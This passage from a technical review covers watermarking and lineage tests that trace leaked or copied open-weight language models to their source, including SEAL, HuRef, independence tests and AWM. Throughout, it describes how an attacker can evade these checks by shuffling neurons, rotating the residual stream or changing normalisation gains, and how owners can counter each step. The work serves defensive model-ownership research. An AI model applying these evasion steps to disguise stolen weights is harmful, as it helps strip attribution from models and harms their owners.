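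Dai and colleagues report that 0.95% of the bits were wrong on average across six models and five kinds of attack, including fine-tuning, distillation and merging. They propose to claim ownership only if every bit matches. If errors were independent at this rate, a 64-bit mark would fail that test almost half the time. Allowing up to eight wrong bits would be more sensible, since an unrelated model would still have only about a $3 \times 10^{-10}$ chance of passing.

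By default, their training attacks change only layers 5 to 10, which makes them milder than training the whole model. In their comparison table, they rate the scheme of Guo and colleagues as harmful to the model and not robust, although Guo and colleagues' own benchmarks show almost no harm to Llama3-8B. They also incorrectly describe the scheme as a constraint on the order of neuron activations, and they did not include it among the 11 methods they tested.

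Reordering neurons or heads doesn't change the hidden state, so it doesn't affect either scheme. Reordering the residual stream would disrupt both, because their secret vectors would no longer line up with the hidden state. Ding and colleagues exclude such changes from their threat model by assuming the attacker preserves the model's internal representations. As with TokenMark, Alice could restore the order by comparing the embedding matrices.

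SEAL's second way of reading the mark avoids this problem. The change to the hidden state slightly shifts the logits, and before release Alice records how each of her vectors affects the logits of selected tokens. She can later recover the bits from the suspect model's logits alone, after correcting for any drift on a set of reference facts. Dai and colleagues report an average error of 1.21% for this method. It is meant for models behind a remote interface, but it works equally well on a leaked file, since Alice can run the model herself. Reordering, scaling and rotation all leave the logits unchanged apart from rounding, so Bob can't hide this mark without changing what the model computes.

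## Recognising the model after the recipient's mark is gone

Bob can erase his identifier by reordering the neurons and heads, but his file still contains Alice's weights. Fernandez and colleagues claim, but did not test, that an owner could still recognise such a file as an unauthorised copy. Alice can use a lineage test, which checks whether one model's weights descend from another's, regardless of which recipient's copy was used.

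If Bob has only reordered his copy, Alice can recognise it using linear assignment. Once she has matched his neurons to hers, all the weights agree exactly, which would never happen with an unrelated model. She needs a better test if he has also trained, pruned or rotated the copy.

A test that ignores the order of the attention heads and neurons can't show who leaked the model. Bob's and Carol's copies differ only in that order, so the test gives the same result for both.

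### Products that don't depend on the order

*HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first treats all of a model's weights as one long vector, and finds that further training hardly changes the vector's direction. Ten models derived from LLaMA-7B had a cosine similarity of at least 99.5% with it, compared with at most 1.5% for four unrelated models of the same size. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with a penalty on this similarity reduced its test scores to the level of guessing. Bob therefore can't easily remove the similarity by training, but he can destroy it by reordering the weights.

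To prevent this, Zeng and colleagues multiply adjoining matrices. If Bob reorders the neurons of a feed-forward block with a permutation matrix $C$, then $W_1$ becomes $W_1C$ and $W_2$ becomes $C^\top W_2$, and

$$W_1C\,C^\top W_2 = W_1W_2 .$$

The product $W_1W_2$ is the sum $\sum_i w_iv_i$, with one term per neuron. In the three-neuron block from the first section, its entries are $3+5=8$ and $-5-1=-6$. After the reordering, they are $0+3+5=8$ and $-1+0-5=-6$. Alice only needs a quantity that is the same in every copy, so it doesn't matter that the product leaves out the activation function and therefore isn't what the block computes.

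Reordering the residual stream with a permutation $P$ still changes the product, to $P^\top W_1W_2P$. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply by token embeddings on both sides. If the rows of $\hat X$ are the embeddings of selected tokens, Bob's copy gives

$$(\hat XP)(P^\top W_1C)(C^\top W_2P)(\hat XP)^\top = \hat X\,W_1W_2\,\hat X^\top .$$

Each entry of the result now belongs to a pair of tokens instead of a pair of coordinates. Bob could also renumber the tokens, but Alice can still identify each one by its text.

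The same construction gives $\hat XW_QW_K^\top\hat X^\top$ and $\hat XW_VW_O\hat X^\top$ for attention. Any invertible matrices that Bob has inserted inside the heads cancel in these products too. Guo and colleagues use a similar product of queries and keys to build their mark. For $\hat X$, Zeng and colleagues choose the rarest tokens that still occur in a large body of text, because further training changes those least. They use only the last two layers, which gives six matrices per model.

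In the same LLaMA-7B family, eight of the ten derived models scored at least 99.2% similarity by this measure. The other two, whose developers had trained them extensively on Chinese, scored 93.6% and 91.4%. The unrelated models scored at most 3.2%.

Alice can store just the six matrices instead of her whole original. Zeng and colleagues also wanted companies to compare models without revealing any weights. They convert the matrices into a picture of a dog, so that related models give similar pictures, and add a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method lets a company prove that it calculated the picture correctly from weights it has committed to, while keeping the weights secret. It is useful when the suspect model is behind a remote interface, but only if the model's operator cooperates.

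### Hiding from the products

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found that an attacker can prevent these products from identifying a copy by rotating the residual stream and choosing new normalisation gains. The products leave out the gains, so the changes don't cancel. An altered copy of Llama 2 7B had a similarity of 8% to 10% with the original, while unrelated models scored up to 13%.

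Alice can probably repair this by multiplying each gain into the next matrices before she takes the products. Bob's new gains then disappear, and his rotation cancels against the embeddings as a permutation does.

Gated blocks need a further correction. Zhu and colleagues infer that the published products use the gate matrix as $W_1$. Bob can flip the signs of randomly chosen neurons' up columns and down rows without changing the output, but this also flips the signs of those neurons' terms in the product of the gate and down matrices. If Alice uses the up matrix as $W_1$ instead, the two sign flips cancel.

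### An exact test for a common starting point

Alice can't tell from a similarity score alone how often unrelated models would score as high. Zhu and colleagues at Stanford therefore turn the comparison into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the two models are independent, meaning that their training started from independent random weights. Such models count as independent even if they trained on the same data or one learned by imitating the other's outputs.

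The test relies on a neuron's position having no meaning in an ordinary network. The random starting weights are drawn the same way for every neuron, and standard training methods such as Adam update every neuron by the same rule. If Alice had started with the same neurons in a different order, training would have given her the same model in that order. If both assumptions hold, training was exactly as likely to produce her model with its neurons shuffled as the model she got.

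Alice measures how similar her model is to the suspect, then shuffles her own neurons 99 times and measures again each time. If the suspect is independent of her model, her real order is as likely to score highest as any of the shuffled ones, so it has a 1 in 100 chance. If it does score highest, the p-value is 0.01. This p-value is exact if her own model was trained as described, whatever the suspect's developer did.

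Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles. Zhu and colleagues avoid them by matching the neurons of the two models through linear assignment. For independent models, every possible matching $\pi$ of $h$ neurons is equally likely. For related models whose neurons are still in place, most neurons match the neuron in the same position. Spearman's rank correlation measures this:

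$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)} .$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 if every neuron matches its counterpart in the same position, and about 0 for a random matching. With 11,008 neurons, chance moves $r$ by only about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence. Fisher's method then combines the p-values of all the blocks into one.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the architecture of Llama 2 7B. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$, the smallest value their computation could represent. The related models included Llemma, which had received 750 billion tokens of further training. The p-values for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also trained two models of the same design on the same data from different random starts, and the weight-based p-values stayed between 0.64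 and 0.82.

However, this exact test fails in the situation that concerns Alice. If Bob shuffles his neurons, the matching is no longer related to their positions, and the p-value looks like that of an independent model. This failure can let Bob escape detection, but it doesn't put an innocent developer at risk of a false accusation.

### A test that survives shuffling

To recognise altered copies, Zhu and colleagues rely on the fact that reordering gated neurons must move each neuron's gate column and up column together. They run the same texts through both models and record each neuron's gate and up activations. They then match neurons between the models, once by gate activations and once by up activations, and calculate the rank correlation between the two matchings.

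Suppose Bob has put three neurons in the order 3, 1, 2. Both matchings then come out as 3, 1, 2, so they agree even though neither is 1, 2, 3. With an unrelated model, one matching might be 2, 1, 3 and the other 3, 2, 1. Rotating the residual stream doesn't help Bob, because the neurons still have the same activations.

The result is no longer an exact p-value, because nobody can list every change an attacker might make, but in practice it behaved like one. The values were spread roughly evenly across the 141 independent pairs and were below $2.2 \times 10^{-308}$ for every related pair. The rotated copy of Llama 2 7B that had evaded detection by the matrix products also gave a value this small.

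The matching uses ordinary cosine similarity, so Bob could probably still defeat it by flipping the signs of all the up columns and down rows, much as he could defeat Luan and colleagues' detector by flipping the signs of the value matrices. Matching by the absolute value of the similarity should prevent this.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, one at a time. Each new block was randomly initialised and then trained to imitate the one it replaced. The test still linked the new blocks to Llama 2, with values below $10^{-170}$ for 31 of the 32 blocks and about $10^{-26}$ for the remaining block, where the imitation had largely failed.

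This suggested a way to test models without gated blocks, such as GPT-2. Alice trains gated blocks to imitate the ordinary ones in both models, then compares the gated blocks. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it gave $3 \times 10^{-61}$, while three unrelated pairs gave values between 0.36 and 0.77.

### Tracing Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1

Because the test works on single blocks, it can show which parts of a model somebody reused. Meta had reported making Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every block of the small models with every block of the large one and counted p-values below $10^{-4}$ as matches. The 3B model required 896 comparisons, so they could expect about 0.09 accidental matches.

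Zhu and colleagues matched all 28 blocks of the 3B model to source blocks in the 8B model, in the same order. The other four of the 8B model's 32 blocks had no counterpart. Meta had also reduced each block from 14,336 neurons to 8,192, and the matching indicated which neurons it had probably kept. For the 1B model, the paper's table gives a source for 13 of the 16 blocks, although Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that they traced every one.

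### Continued training, pruning and larger test sets

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *HuRef*, reports the most extensive results for a later lineage test. Its method needs only the embedding, query and key matrices of the two models, and takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

It starts by matching the columns of the two embedding matrices through linear assignment, using the absolute value of the cosine similarity. This recovers both the order of the residual stream and any sign flips. The method then compares the query and key matrices layer by layer, using a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For a matrix $A$ with one row per residual-stream coordinate, let $K_A = AA^\top$, which contains the inner product of every pair of rows. Then

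$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_AHK_BH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_AHK_AH)\;\mathrm{tr}(K_BHK_BH)}},$$

where $H$ subtracts the averages. If Bob rotates the queries by an orthogonal matrix $U$, then $(AU)(AU)^\top = AUU^\top A^\top = AA^\top$, so the score stays the same. Reordering the heads cancels in the same way. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models by their attention patterns, relies on the same proof.

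Plain CKA gives unrelated matrices misleadingly high scores. The diagonal of $K_A$ contains the squared lengths of the rows, which are positive in any matrix, so two diagonals always resemble each other. For two random square matrices, the diagonals alone give a score of about 0.5. *AWM* therefore uses a corrected version that leaves out the diagonals and whose scores average zero for unrelated matrices.

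The test set contained 60 pairs of related models, ten for each of six kinds of change: fine-tuning, continued training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens, reinforcement learning, adding images or sound, pruning, and conversion into a mixture of experts (a model that runs only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token). It also contained 90 unrelated pairs from ten models with 7 billion parameters and ten with 13 billion.

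Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The unrelated pairs averaged 0.49% for the smaller models and 0.26% for the larger, with a maximum of 1.5%. The lowest-scoring related pair was Llama 3 8B and a one-billion-parameter model pruned from it, whose reported z-score of 12 corresponds to a similarity of about 4%. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the 2023 matrix products detected 87% of the related pairs, but only half of those with continued training. Another method, which compares internal representations, gave unrelated models average scores of 42% and 47%, with some above 95%.

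Finding no false positives in 90 pairs is still compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, and all the pairs came from only 20 models. The related models were also ordinary published ones that nobody had tried to disguise. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports tests of other methods on copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B whose neurons, attention and residual stream were deliberately shuffled, separately and together. Shuffling greatly lowered the scores from comparing weights directly, while those from the matrix products and several CKA-based methods remained stable. This supports the claim by Fernandez and colleagues for copies that an attacker has shuffled but not otherwise changed.

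A general rotation of the residual stream would probably defeat the method in *AWM*. The method's analysis of the embeddings allows for permutations, sign flips and a common scale factor, but Bob can use any rotation once he has multiplied the normalisation gains into the next matrices. Before applying the method, Alice could undo the rotation with the polar decomposition that Zhang and Goldstein use. Zhu and colleagues warn that fitting a rotation to a pair of matrices can make unrelated models look aligned. She should therefore fit the rotation to the embeddings and check it on other layers, because a rotation that fits one matrix by accident is unlikely to fit the others.

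All four tests need the suspect's weights, or at least the matrices they compare. They differ in what Alice has to keep.

| Test | What Alice needs from her original | Works after reordering | Works after rotating the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | Six stored matrices | Yes | Not if the gains also change |
| Exact independence test | The up matrices, or the full model to compare activations | No | Not with the up matrices |
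| Test with two matchings | The full model, or its stored activations on chosen texts | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding match and CKA | The embedding, query and key matrices | Yes | Probably not |

None of them needs a codebook or a list of recipients, and Alice can use them on a model that she never marked.

### Shared ancestry and ownership disputes

Two models can be related even if neither developer copied the other. Alpaca and Vicuna both descend from LLaMA-7B, with similarities of 99.91% and 99.80% to it in the 2023 measurements. By geometry, their similarity to each other must be at least 99.4%, although different teams fine-tuned them. Zhu and colleagues count such pairs as dependent, which is correct for their hypothesis but would be a false positive if one developer were accused of stealing from the other.

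If Alice built her model on an open one, a positive result may show only that she and the suspect's developer started from the same public weights. She could put the heads and neurons of all three models in the same order, subtract the public weights from the other two, and check whether the remaining changes resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues leave the problem of telling apart fine-tuned versions of one base model to future work.

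Comparing the weights doesn't establish whose model came first. If Alice's weights match Bob's, he can claim that she copied him. She needs dated evidence, such as training records, earlier checkpoints, or a cryptographic commitment published before the dispute. She also has to show that he had no right to use or pass on the weights, which depends on the licence.

Sometimes only part of a model is related to another. When Zhu and colleagues compared StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which is only partly a Transformer, with Mistral 7B, they found p-values of about $10^{-16}$ for the embeddings and $10^{-190}$ for one query matrix. The gate and up matrices they tested gave 0.52 and 0.72, which is no evidence of copying. A negative result doesn't rule out that a developer trained a new model on the outputs of Alice's, because the new model's weights count as independent by this definition.

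Correctly identifying a leaked model's ancestor may not reveal who leaked it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu-70B, which leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B, but this does not identify the person responsible for the leak. If Alice finds that a leaked model descends from hers, she can limit her search to people who had access to a copy. To choose among them, she needs a surviving mark or evidence from outside the weights, such as download records.
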